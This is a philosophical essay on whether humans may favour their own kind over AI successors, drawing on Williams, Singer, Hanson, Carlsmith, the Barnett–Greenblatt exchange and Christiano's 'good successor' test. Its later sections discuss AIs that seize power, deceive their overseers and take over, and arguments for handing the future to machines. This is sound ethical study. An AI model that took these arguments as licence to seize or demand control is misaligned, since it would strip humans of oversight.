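A total utilitarian has his own reason to refuse such a bet for now, since he could share first and investigate whether the machines are conscious. In a future lasting a million years, letting humans keep their 1 percent for another century would reduce the total value by less than a millionth, even if the machines turned out to be conscious. Any realistic chance of finding out in that century would be worth more than this loss.

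## Loyalty to one's own kind

Someone may refuse to make way for happier machines without having a theory of welfare. They may just say that humans are their own kind, much as Musk did when he asked Page what team he was on. Bernard Williams thought this could be a good reason, and in *The Human Prejudice* he tried to explain why it differs from racism.

### "It's a human being"

Williams thinks human beings can matter more to us without mattering more to the universe, because in his view nothing matters to the universe. Suppose someone hears that human beings are trapped in a burning building. She sends as much help as she can without asking how intelligent they are. Her reason is that they're human, and Williams denies that she needs a further one.

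An obvious objection to favouring humans because they are human is that "he's white" has the same form as "he's human". Williams replies that racists, when pressed, seldom gave skin colour as their only reason and instead made false claims of inferiority. People who favour humans do so openly, for instance when they speak of human rights. They usually offer no further reason, and it is hard to see what they could offer. Humans have literature, but it's unclear why that would justify eating pigs. Williams adds that if spectacular achievements were the test, insects would do very well, since their diversification is as amazing as anything in evolution.

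Williams concedes that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. A critic could say that a preference nobody can support is a deeper prejudice than one supported by bad arguments. Williams makes a stronger case against the alternative his critics propose. Singer thinks killing humans is usually worse than killing animals because humans are usually persons, meaning beings who are aware of themselves as existing over time. Williams asks why being a person should be morally relevant when being human isn't. If the answer is that we value self-awareness, he can reply that we value human beings too.

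That gives neither view an advantage, but we can still ask how each property bears on the treatment in question. Self-awareness plausibly affects what a being loses by dying, while being human doesn't by itself. Being human becomes relevant if it matters that the person choosing is human too. But then the reason is that "she's one of us", and any creature with a concept of "us" could use the same reason to favor its own kind.

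### Aliens who mean well

So far, only humans can argue from loyalty to their own kind. Williams points out that oppressed human groups come of age when they begin to speak for themselves, whereas animals will always depend on humans as their trustees. The only moral question about animals is therefore how we should treat them. Intelligent visitors from space could reply with the same argument, and so could a machine with interests of its own.

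Williams thinks that if alien visitors wanted to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should defend ourselves. He finds two other cases harder. In the first, the aliens are benevolent but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live closely with us. They may also want to make the world more disgusting by our standards. In the second, the aliens are reasonably good-looking and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. The second case is close to what some advocates of handover hope for.

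Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would campaign under the banner "Defend humanity" and appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. He thinks we already have this ethical concept and use it whenever we give humans special consideration. We have never had to spell it out, because no other creature has been able to use it against us.

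The collaborators appeal to principles they share with the aliens. *The Human Prejudice* allows that such principles may exist, but they might not tell two very different species how to live together, and the best arrangement could be a non-aggression pact at a distance. Williams then imagines that the aliens conclude, fairly and with great foresight, that human prejudices are incurable and that things will never improve here until they remove us. A collaborator who balks at this has to wonder whether his reluctance is one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks that anyone who has followed the argument this far can only ask, "Which side are you on?"

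Reversing the roles exposes a gap in this argument. If an equally wise human civil service replaced the managing aliens and painlessly edited its citizens' minds for the sake of stability, most people would resist that too. They therefore object to having their minds altered without permission, whatever species the managers belong to. The case of the disgusting aliens doesn't isolate loyalty either, since humans can disgust each other, and the aliens might find us just as hard to look at. Even if the aliens planned to remove humanity, a collaborator could reject both loyalty and surrender by saying that nobody may kill persons to improve the neighbourhood. That principle would also protect the aliens from us, so he needn't worry that it is self-serving.

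### Singer's and Savulescu's objections

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's response to Williams's question. Singer thinks the right and courageous reply is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded, well-informed judge would ever decide to remove humanity. But if removal were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should overcome our tribal instinct and accept it. Presumably he would tell the aliens the same if they were the incurable ones, so his view passes the role-reversal test, though few people would accept what it demands. Grau, who defends Williams, admires Singer's candour and doubts that further argument can do much to settle the disagreement.

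The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary. On his account, being human is a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed. He imagines that we discover half the people we know are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind, he argues, so species can't be what matters to us. Grau replies that this shows only that the biologist's concept of a human being is unimportant. Williams relies on the everyday one, which people had long before genetics, and we would still count the silicon people as human. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau credits her with a similar reading.

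The reply works, but it gives humanists a looser definition of humanity than many of them want. If the silicon people count as human because they have always lived among us as humans do, then belonging to humanity depends partly on sharing in human life, and some machines might come to do that.

Savulescu also points out that doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients with severe brain damage, which he takes to show that we value persons rather than humans as such. Grau answers with an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who observed that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no self-awareness, yet most people would be horrified to see someone treat it as meat. Diamond's example is good evidence that people value humanity as such, but weaker evidence that humans may outbid machines for land, because respect for the dead takes almost nothing from anyone else.

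When Savulescu considers a posthuman who tries to kill a human for the sake of a better world, he allows the human to resist, but out of self-interest. Grau rightly objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether a believer in universal *morality* could justify resisting. Savulescu would have answered better by appealing to a right not to be killed, though that fits badly with his claim, also quoted by Grau, that smarter people have more of a right to live.

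Savulescu and Grau's dispute about reasons is more awkward for humanists. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could lead her to do it. Savulescu objects that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care. Grau answers that Williams left plenty of room for reflection and imagination to change what people care about. That reply helps with parents, but a machine might have no motive from which any amount of reflection would lead it to care about humans. On Williams's view, such a machine would have no reason to spare us, so we could fight it but couldn't argue that it had overlooked one.

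### Humanity as a family

Some opponents of successionism compare loyalty to humanity with loyalty to family. People love their relatives more than strangers with similar qualities, and hardly anyone would agree to sterilise their own family so that cleverer and kinder people could replace it. If that preference needs no defence, perhaps wanting one's descendants to be human needs none either. Some go further and hold that people may protect their own line, and their own part of the universe, without first proving that this is the best use of the matter in it. This view can allow slow change, as long as each generation welcomes the next and nobody is forcibly replaced.

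The comparison between loyalty to family and loyalty to species is weaker when it concerns the distant future. A man who would do anything for his daughter may feel no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to the machines that might live instead of them. Love for his family gives him a strong reason to protect people he knows, but a much weaker one to keep the species going.

In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) found that the preference for humans is weaker in children than in adults, which is some evidence that it isn't innate. They told participants in the United States and Spain about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, then asked which of two sinking boats to save. Children aged 6 to 10 chose the human over the monkey less often than adults did, even when the two were equally clever.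 The preference might still be biological, since many biological traits appear late, but that wouldn't justify it. The urge to hurt one's enemies is probably biological too, and decent people try to control it.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for a better basis for favouring humans. They start with someone who can save either his brother or two strangers from drowning. Many people would let him save his brother, but wouldn't let him pass over the two strangers to save a third just because he and the third were of the same race. A relationship must therefore have some value of its own before it can justify favouritism. They suggest that the history humans share has such value. Chimpanzees share part of that history, but only humans took part in the period when we developed the capacities that set us apart.

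Pugh and colleagues then return to Williams's burning building. In the first version, the rescuer can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien who is a person, and they think she must save the alien. In the second, a human person and an alien person are trapped, and they find it plausible that she may choose the human. So loyalty to humanity, if it is reasonable at all, comes into play only after we have met our duties to persons of every kind. Even this modest version has trouble ruling out racial loyalty, because a racist can also point to a shared history. Pugh and colleagues admit that their sketch needs further defence.

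The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. We might refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid to make room for a finer one, and a family might keep a rickety table because of the conversations they had around it. Cohen thought we have both kinds of reason to preserve human beings, who are valuable and are also *us*. His bias passes the label swap because it protects any valuable thing that already exists, including machines with valuable lives once there are any. But Cohen conceded that a large enough gain could outweigh it, and successionists promise enormous gains.

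The 8 trillion digital minds in the example were 16 times as efficient as humans. A person who otherwise adds up welfare would therefore have to count a human's welfare more than 16 times as heavily as a machine's to avoid handing everything over. Counting it twice or even ten times as heavily would not be enough. The weak partiality that Pugh and colleagues describe could break a tie, but it couldn't outweigh a 16-fold difference in efficiency.

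### Two meanings of "humans first"

"Humans first" can mean that humans matter more no matter who is judging, so even a machine ought to put them first. It can also mean that each kind may put its own members first, so humans may put humans first.

If a humanist claims that humans matter more than machines, and not only to other humans, a machine could claim the reverse with equal confidence. At least one of these claims is false, and neither side has shown which. The humanist's claim fails unless it rests on something that humans have and machines lack. Machines may also have the usual candidates, such as language, culture and moral reasoning. The belief that God gave humanity a special place does provide a ground that machines might lack, but it will persuade only people who share it.

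The claim that each kind may favour its own passes the label-swap test because it doesn't mention humans. But a humanist who makes this claim must also let machines favour machines. If a machine in a burning hospital rescued another conscious machine and left behind a human in equal danger, the humanist couldn't complain of prejudice. A machine could also claim the right to protect its line without proving anything, and so could the head of an AI company who regards the machine as his life's work.

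### When the rescuer isn't human

Psychologists have tested whether people will make this concession. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 participants in all. In one, participants chose between a human and a chimpanzee with greater mental capacities, and 53.3 percent chose the human while 28.9 percent chose the chimpanzee. Superior intelligence therefore can't be the main reason that people favour humans. To find the main reason, the researchers changed the species of the chooser.

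In Study 3a, 394 Americans read about scientists who were comparing clever chimpanzees with cognitively impaired humans of similar ability. An accident had locked some of each inside the facility, and a single rescuer could bring food to either the humans or the chimpanzees. Among participants told that the rescuer was human, 79 percent said it should feed the humans, and among those told that it was a chimpanzee, 60 percent said it should feed the chimpanzees. Most participants in both groups therefore favored loyalty to the rescuer's own kind, but the majority was smaller when the rescuer was a chimpanzee.

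Study 3b had 214 participants and used two invented alien species, Atlans and Bredlans, whose mental capacities were as advanced as a human's. This time participants could also say that the rescuer should flip a coin. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer.

| Rescuer | Choice | Save the human | Flip a coin | Save the alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human or Atlan | 55.8 | 43.2 | 1.0 |
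| Atlan | Human or Atlan | 13.6 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| Human | Human or Bredlan | 48.1 | 50.9 | 1.0 |
| Atlan | Human or Bredlan | 18.2 | 71.8 | 10.0 |

The bottom row is the most revealing because the Atlan there belongs to neither species. If humans mattered more regardless of who was choosing, the Atlan should save the human, but only 18.2 percent of participants thought so. Caviola and colleagues call that attitude species-absolutism. They call the view that everyone should favour their own species-relativism, and compare it to an American who says "America first" and accepts that a French person will say "France first". They found some support for both views. The difference between 55.8 and 40.1 percent suggests that some people endorse loyalty to one's own kind for humans but not for Atlans. Many participants favoured neither side and chose to flip a coin.

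Each participant judged only one kind of rescuer, so we can't tell from the experiment which individuals would have contradicted themselves. In a proper role-reversal test, the same person would answer both questions and then be asked about any difference. Participants also said what the rescuer *should* do, and someone who recommends flipping a coin might still think an Atlan is allowed to save its friend. And people may not feel the same way about machines as they do about imaginary aliens.

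### How far each side may go

Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that the tiger attacking him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. If mutual permission means only this, it just allows both sides to fight with a clear conscience.

The more extra weight each side may give its own welfare, the more often they would fight. Suppose humans and machines want the same valley, which is worth 10 units of welfare to the humans and 15 to the machines, and each side may count its own welfare double. The humans compare 20 with 15, the machines compare 30 with 10, and both claim the valley. If its value to the humans stays at 10, both sides claim it whenever it is worth between 5 and 20 to the machines. With tenfold weight, the range is 1 to 100.

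This is a problem for a humanist who relies on loyalty alone. To keep the human share against machines that are 16 times as efficient, he needs a weight above 16. But the machines may use the same weight, and could then take land that is worth 16 times as much to the humans as to them.

Families avoid this trouble by treating keeping and taking differently. A mother may spend her salary on her own child even though it would do far more good elsewhere, but she may not rob the child next door. A judge may love his son and still may not try his case. People seem to make a similar distinction between species. In a further study by Caviola and colleagues, 63.3 percent of participants would help a human before an Atlan, but only 35.1 percent were willing to harm an Atlan in order to help a human. (For monkeys, the figures were 81.8 and 57 percent.)

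Both sides could therefore accept a rule that lets each favour its own kind with what it rightfully owns, but forbids killing or robbing the other. The ban on killing is the easiest part to agree on, since whichever side turns out to be weaker will want it. It isn't enough, because machines could crowd humans out through purchases alone, without hurting anyone. The two sides also have to agree on who owns what, and a first-come rule favours humans only if they came first. If machines already owned everything and then created us, we would think ourselves entitled not only to be loyal to each other but also to have enough to live on and some means of keeping it. A humanist who says so has to offer the same to any digital minds that humans create.

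Dividing up the universe might settle much of this. People who want an ordinary human life could have the nearby galaxies, and more adventurous minds could have the rest. But this wouldn't satisfy people who care about what happens outside their own share, such as someone who can't bear animals suffering in another galaxy.

### Loyalty among the strong and the weak

Williams remarks in *The Human Prejudice* that many people, perhaps most people of a critical disposition, dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He says that why they do so is a good question, but he doesn't pursue it. A likely answer is that loyalty helps a weak group defend itself, while in a strong group it mostly adds to an advantage. For example, people who organise to save a minority language are protecting something that would otherwise disappear, which is usually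 not true of people who organise to promote the majority's language.

If that is the explanation, the principle refers to power and not to any particular group, so it passes the label swap. It also implies that "Defend humanity" should sound suspicious now, while humans are dominant, at least when the slogan is used against pigs or against digital minds that people can switch off. The slogan would become respectable once machines were in charge, but by then it might be useless to the humanists who want to use it.

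A humanist can reply that a group may prepare for a loss of power it can see coming. That is reasonable, but dominant groups have often said they were about to become victims and used that fear to keep others subordinate. We can distinguish fair preparation from oppression by what the group does with its remaining power. For example, a rule that nobody may copy itself to gain an electoral majority protects humans later and treats machines fairly now. Banning machines from ever owning anything would protect humans only by subjecting machines to the treatment humans fear for themselves.

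Humans could also be dominant and subordinate at once, with machines above them and farm animals below. They could then defend loyalty to their own kind as a reason to resist a machine government, but not as a justification for slaughterhouses. If any digital minds under human control already have interests, people who sympathise with loyalty in subordinate groups owe those minds some of that sympathy.

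## Successors as heirs, and whether they would have yielded to us

People who are loyal to humanity usually extend that loyalty to people who don't exist yet. They hope for grandchildren, knowing they would find some of the ways those grandchildren live strange. Several defenders of machine succession ask for the same attitude towards AIs. They hold that AIs are our descendants, and that no generation may veto the next just because it dislikes how the next will live.

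The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the comparison in *Mind Children* (1988), which treats future machines as the offspring of our minds. He later wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out once we can no longer contribute. Sutton, by contrast, has said that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and feel proud, or as strangers and feel horrified. If he is right, the family tie can't oblige anyone who chooses to see them as strangers.

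In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), Matthew Barnett relies less on the family analogy. (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) He doesn't see why the important moral boundary should be between humans and other minds, since human values would drift dramatically even if humans stayed in charge. He thinks he might identify more with a copy of himself, trained as a language model on his personal data, than with humanity as a whole. Barnett, who later co-founded an AI company, has also said he would give AIs some control of the future, just as he would give it to children who don't share his exact values.

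The economist Robin Hanson has the most developed version of this view. He thinks that people who fear AI are mostly afraid of difference, and that they "other" the AIs, treating them as an alien out-group.

### Hanson's argument and the ancient Greeks

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps. First, people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and to have values that would make the future worthless. Second, AIs are no more likely than future humans to do these things or have such values. Third, the extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

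Hanson defends the second step by predicting that AIs will resemble us, because companies will design them for jobs that humans now do and the law will restrain them as it restrains people. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, because a machine can fit into the human economy without sharing human values, and laws may stop protecting humans if AIs have most of the hard power.

Hanson also expects future humans to differ from us more than we like to think. Values have changed enormously over history, he argues, mainly through competition, accident and economic change and not because people reasoned their way to better ones. According to *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, this drift is itself a misalignment between future and present society, and it would continue even if engineers learned to make AIs as well aligned as humans are. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, describes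 Hanson as fitting the fear of AI into a wider fear of the future. (Forethought, a research organisation, has published a defence of handover that makes a similar point about drift.)

Suppose Hanson is right that our distant descendants will have values we would find worthless even after careful thought. Carlsmith points out that this is no reason to relax about AI. It gives someone who wants the future to be good a reason to worry about the descendants too. Like Nozick's meat-eater, such a person can restore consistency by changing their attitude toward either AI or the descendants.

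Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't arrange for people more like themselves to live in our place. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone who comes into existence is glad of whatever led to it. If we accidentally created a civilisation that wanted as much suffering as possible, its members would be glad that we hadn't interfered. In a standpoint swap, we would instead ask whether the Greeks would be glad. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have changed his mind if we could have explained why it is wrong. He would then be glad that he hadn't fixed our values in advance. Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change in values since then. If we would still horrify the Greeks after they had heard all our arguments, their example gives us no reason to welcome heirs who would horrify us.

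Carlsmith has the better argument about what we should hope for, but that doesn't settle what a generation may do about heirs it dislikes. Few of us think the Greeks could have justly sterilised their children to prevent the modern world. In Carlsmith's gentler example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. This doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never exists. He adds that today's AI training is less innocent, since developers don't create a finished mind from nothing.

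### How strange an heir may be

If strange values don't disqualify grandchildren, a humanist needs to say why they disqualify machines. One answer is that a very powerful mind with slightly wrong values would ruin everything. Carlsmith applies this answer to people in *An even deeper atheism*. Two moral views that agree in ordinary life can diverge completely when someone pursues them without limit. For example, a utilitarian who wants the most happiness and one who wants only the least suffering both give to charity, but the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. If small differences in values are fatal, each should fear the other as much as any machine. By the same reasoning, I should distrust everyone else and even my future self, because reading a book might change my values.

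Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion and thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than a machine that wanted only paperclips. But a humanist who sets such a high standard for machines has to explain why any human meets it.

A better answer depends on how much the heir gets. Killing and theft justify resistance in a way that odd tastes do not. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, imagines a law-abiding human sect whose members spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their garages. By ordinary liberal standards this is their own business, but people could defend themselves if the sect broke into someone else's garage to make paperclips out of the car.

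The sect, though, controls only its own garages. Human grandchildren inherit the world jointly, and billions of them have different values, so no single taste decides everything. An AI that inherited the whole universe would share control with no one. Most people would be just as alarmed if one human grandchild inherited it all, so this difference matters whether the heir is a human or an AI. A large population of AIs that disagreed with one another would come closer to passing the test.

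Alexander contrasts two such futures on Astral Codex Ten. In the optimistic one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art we can't understand and remember humans fondly. In the pessimistic one, a single unconscious machine kills everyone and erases human history because the records contain atoms it can use. He could side with Page in the first case and with Musk in the second, which suggests that calling AIs our descendants does little to settle whether they should replace us.

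### Six differences between grandchildren and machines

*Inherited traits.* Children share our genes and most of our emotions, while AIs get their concepts from human writing. Genes can't matter for their own sake, because an adopted child is as much an heir as any other, and being related to us wouldn't make a psychopathic dictator a better successor. Genes matter as evidence of what a successor will care about. Every human generation so far has felt something like love, boredom and shame, but a machine might understand these perfectly without caring about any of them. This is a reason for caution with machines, though it would be a weaker one if we learned how to check what they care about.

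In a conversation with Carlsmith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared AI training to childhood. He said that parents punish children for saying things that go against their culture's values, that the children gradually become like their parents, and that by default something similar seems to work for AI models. But plenty of obedient children turn out quite differently once they leave home, and Carlsmith worried that even in humans, what someone says may not reflect what drives their choices.

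C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* draws a sharper distinction, which Carlsmith applies to AI in *On the abolition of man*. Lewis compared traditional teachers, who pass on values they think bind them too, to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. He compared "conditioners" to poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Most of us would resent learning that our parents had conditioned us in this way, so a developer who does it to a machine can't also claim to have raised the machine as his child.

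But developers can't leave a machine's values alone. A child whose parents don't interfere still grows up with human drives, while a machine's values depend on the data and rewards that somebody selects. It is unclear what it would mean for developers not to veto those values, since choosing the training method already rules out most of the minds they could have made.

Human generations live side by side for decades, so the old can argue with the young, and power passes between them slowly. Humans and AIs would also overlap, possibly for longer. But if human babies became stronger and cleverer than their parents within a week, the parents would want safeguards, however long the two generations then lived together. Ordinary overlap reassures us because children are weak while their characters form.

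A couple who have a child choose to become parents, but if AIs are our children, the few companies making them would turn everyone else into parents without their consent. This difference doesn't depend on species, since we would also want a say over humans who could mass-produce babies, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example. The ban on vetoes also has a limit, because declining to build a successor wrongs nobody, just as declining to have a child wrongs nobody.

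Hanson sometimes measures value drift against economic growth instead of years. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 234 years to double ten times, and one that doubles every year takes ten. If values changed by the same amount in both cases, the slow change would mostly affect people not yet born, and each generation could decide what to accept from the next. The fast change would make living people strangers in their own society. People would object to that even if a human revolution had caused it, and the objection doesn't apply to machines that took over slowly.

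Children usually inherit because their parents have died of causes the children had no part in. Many legal systems don't let a murderer inherit from the victim, and the descendants argument supports an AI that kills us no more than it supports a grandson who kills his grandparents. The argument may also depend on the parents dying at all. If doctors cured ageing, healthy 300-year-old parents wouldn't have to give their house to their children, though the young would need some way of getting a fair share of the world. Humans who are still alive when AIs arrive are in the same position as those parents.

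The argument still gives us reason not to reject a machine merely for having odd tastes, but its defenders have to require consent, a slow transition and no killing, much as they would if the heirs were human. Parents don't owe it to their children to bow out, so Moravec's advice that we do so needs some further reason.

### Aliens, dogs and AIs

Barnett tested the opposing side's consistency in December 2023, in the comments under his own question about arguments for AI risk. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had written there that his concern wasn't about the human species and that he might rather turn the universe over to aliens than to AIs. On 23 December, Greenblatt estimated that alien control would be worth 50 to 90 percent as much as human control, and that control by AIs that had taken over would probably be worth 10 to 30 percent as much. He said he would also be pretty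 happy with dogs in control, if someone raised them to human intelligence by reasonable means and kept whatever makes them dogs.

Barnett found it bizarre to prefer aliens to AIs, because developers train AIs on human data and will try to align them, whereas no similar process pushes aliens towards our values. He compared the preference to favouring aliens over our own genetically engineered descendants, and suspected a bias towards "evolved" or "biological" beings.

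Greenblatt used a role reversal to argue that aliens and dogs are in roughly our position, so we should be fine with swapping places. He also gave less weight to those of his values that depend on the accidents of human evolution. He rated the aliens lower mainly because they might be sadistic or lack empathy.

His other reason is that he was judging only AIs that had seized power against their makers' intentions, and such a takeover would be evidence that training had gone wrong. He thought a takeover of this kind was about 25 percent likely. He imagined developers training an AI on text for the equivalent of 100 million years, then selecting it for results in a way that rewarded tricking its overseers. Barnett answered that evolution and culture reward deception too, and that a human who became world dictator might not do what he had promised.

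The charge of bias mostly fails, because Greenblatt said he would think better of AIs that hadn't taken over. But his comparison isn't quite fair, because the aliens in it are given the universe while the AIs seize it. To isolate the difference between aliens and AIs, he would need to give a figure for aliens who had deceived and overthrown us, which would presumably be well below 90 percent, and another for AIs that humans had freely chosen as heirs.

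Barnett's and Greenblatt's numbers were surprisingly close. Barnett estimated that unaligned AI built tomorrow would have 15 percent of the value of aligned AI built tomorrow, and Greenblatt wondered whether they had only minor quantitative disagreements. But their reasons differed. Barnett cares a great deal about people alive now and their communities, while Greenblatt cares mostly about what happens to the resources of the far future.

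They disagreed again when Barnett argued in a later essay that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer aligned AI, because a machine may get as much satisfaction from a paperclip as a person gets from a luxury watch. Greenblatt replied that this mostly misses the point for utilitarians who care about the whole scale of the future. He argued that a machine's enjoyment of making paperclips is a by-product, and that a civilisation trying to create good lives could probably create far more of them with the same resources.

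### Christiano's test for a good successor

Greenblatt said he broadly agreed with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. Christiano calls an AI *aligned* if it tries to do what its operators want. Giving such an AI great power doesn't mean giving up control, so his question is about AIs that pursue goals of their own.

He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. On a scale where aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. Greenblatt's aliens, at 0.5 to 0.9, don't qualify on their own merits.

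Christiano distinguishes being a good successor from deserving sympathy. A machine deserves sympathy if it can suffer or flourish, and it is a good successor if it would do good things with the universe. A conscious tyrant would deserve sympathy without being a good successor. Christiano fears that compassionate people will slip from arguing that we should care about an AI's welfare to arguing that we should be happy with whatever it does. Companies may also make machines that are better than humans at seeming human, which would make anyone who doubts them look like a moral monster.

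He thinks we compare AIs to children too readily, and that they may be more like corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxy pursuing a goal distantly related to profit. Neither comparison is accurate, as he says, but the corporation is a useful corrective to Moravec, because people also create corporations without feeling obliged to leave them the universe.

The distinction doesn't make it easy to treat AIs well. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating the AIs. A humanist who refuses to let machines succeed us can't assume that he may do anything necessary to keep them obedient.

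### Civilisations that might change places

Christiano still thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he appeals to the Golden Rule. If aligning AI is very difficult, an alien mind that we could create is in somewhat the same position relative to us as we might have been in relative to someone else. We have all the power only because we got here first. A good cosmic citizen might hand over control rather than risk extinction.

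To make the symmetry exact, he imagines a way of building AI that he admits is hopelessly impractical. We simulate a planet like Earth and rerun evolution until a civilisation appears. When it is slightly less mature than ours, we show it the real world and give it control. If every civilisation did this instead of accepting a 10 percent risk of extinction, they would all exchange worlds and none would die out.

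Selfish civilisations would accept a new world without giving up their own. To address this, Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilisation first and releasing it only if it would yield its own world to others. We might be in such a test ourselves, in which case our willingness to yield would get us released.

We can calculate when yielding is the better policy. Let *q* be the chance that a civilisation like ours is the builder rather than the one built, *p* the risk of losing everything by refusing to yield, and *v* the value to us of the other civilisation's rule, where our own rule is worth 1. Suppose that builder and built follow the same policy.

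| Shared policy | If we are the builder | If we are the built |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | *v* | 1 |
| Refuse | 1 − *p* | 0 |

Yielding is worth *qv* + (1 − *q*) on average, and refusing is worth *q*(1 − *p*). Yielding is better when

*q* < 1 / (2 − *p* − *v*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.5, *q* has to be below about 0.71. So a civilisation can have reason to yield to one that isn't a good successor by Christiano's definition, if there is a fair chance that it is itself the one asking for release. With *v* = 0.2, the middle of Greenblatt's range for AIs, the limit falls only to 0.59. Even if the other's rule is worth nothing to us, the limit is 0.53.

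We should be suspicious of that last figure because it depends on the assumption that the two choices are linked. If our yielding has no bearing on whether anyone yields to us, only the builder's column matters, and refusing wins by 0.9 to 0.5. If the link is partial, let *d* be how much more likely a builder is to release us if we are the kind that yields. Yielding is then better when (1 − *q*)*d* is greater than *q*(1 − *p* − *v*). At even odds of being the builder, *d* must be above 0.4.

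The link could arise if very similar civilisations reason in the same way, so that each can treat its own decision as a sign of the other's. Or the builder might test us and act on the result, in which case our choice causes our release. Christiano thinks the testing version should persuade even people who count only the effects of their acts. But he notes that this version depends on how well the builder can read our intentions, and on whether a civilisation can look nice and then defect.

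The calculation also assumes that:

- both sides would gain or lose about the same amount;
- a civilisation that nobody releases gets nothing, and one that somebody releases faces no further danger;
- *q* stays the same whatever policy civilisations follow, although a universe full of refusers would build few simulations to be inside;
- the simulation itself does no harm, although rerunning evolution could mean creating an enormous number of suffering animals and people.

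A commenter on Christiano's essay generalised the exchange as a Markov chain, a model in which a process moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Each civilisation is a state, and it may pass control to another civilisation or reach an end state such as extinction or aligned AI. The aim is to choose a policy that leads to good end states as often as possible.

Suppose each member of a group has a 30 percent chance of ending well by itself, a 10 percent chance of extinction, and a 60 percent chance of passing control to another member. The chance *x* that the chain ends well satisfies *x* = 0.3 + 0.6*x*, so it is 75 percent. If half the transfers go by mistake to civilisations that waste everything, the chance falls to about 43 percent. This is why the commenter warned against yielding to civilisations that would yield to just anyone. Avoiding such mistakes is a serious practical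 problem, since another comment suggested that predicting how aliens would behave might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

The AIs that companies are likely to build don't fit the model well. Their makers train them on human writing, and they have never been a civilisation with a world of their own to give up. Developers could train almost any machine to say that it would have yielded to us, so such a statement would be weak evidence. Christiano finds the argument extremely compelling only if the AI comes from the same range of possible civilisations as we do, and he grants that there are almost certainly differences.

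Reciprocity also leaves out anyone who could never be the builder. Pigs, for example, will not simulate a civilisation, so a policy justified only by the hope of a similar favour gives no reason to help them. Christiano's own motive is broader, since he wants to help people in poverty and animals on factory farms who have little to offer him, because he would have wanted their help if their situations were reversed.

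### Keeping the option to yield

Even if we could build a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer aligned AI because of its *option value*, the benefit of deciding later with better information. Humans with an aligned AI could think for a long time before deciding whether to hand over the universe, which they couldn't take back afterward. He therefore treats a good successor as a plan B, in case alignment proves too difficult. In 2018 he guessed that it might recover about 25 percent of the value lost by building unaligned AI, though he thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90 percent.

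Christiano regards finding a good successor as a separate problem from alignment, and one that could be easier. Alexander disagrees, arguing on Astral Codex Ten that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate. If Alexander is right and alignment fails, an attempt to make a good successor is likely to fail for the same reasons. The two problems are separate in Christiano's simulation, because evolution produces the other civilisation's values and nobody has to design them, but nobody can build that simulation.

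How much is lost by waiting depends on whose welfare counts. Barnett thought aligned AI built in 100 years would be worth only half as much as aligned AI built tomorrow, because most of the people and communities he cares about would be gone. On that view, delaying to preserve option value sacrifices a lot, while on a total utilitarian view a century's delay loses almost nothing.

The option-value argument passes the label swap, since any mind in power could use it. A machine that ruled the universe would also have reason to keep control while it decided whether to share it with us. But to those without power, a ruler who never finishes deciding looks the same as one who has refused. If every builder waited forever, no built civilisation would go free, and a shared policy of yielding would benefit nobody. Humans who rely on option value should therefore be able to say what evidence would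 persuade them to yield, and be willing to accept the same terms from a machine that had power over them.

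## When the more capable serve, rule or uplift the less capable

A more capable kind of mind could serve a less capable one, govern it, or raise it to its own level instead of replacing it. Humanists mostly want AI to serve, and ask that it remain a tool. That is fine if AI has no interests, because then using it can't wrong it. Otherwise, humanists need a principle that permits a less capable kind to keep a more capable one working for its whole existence.

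### Humans in the service of ants

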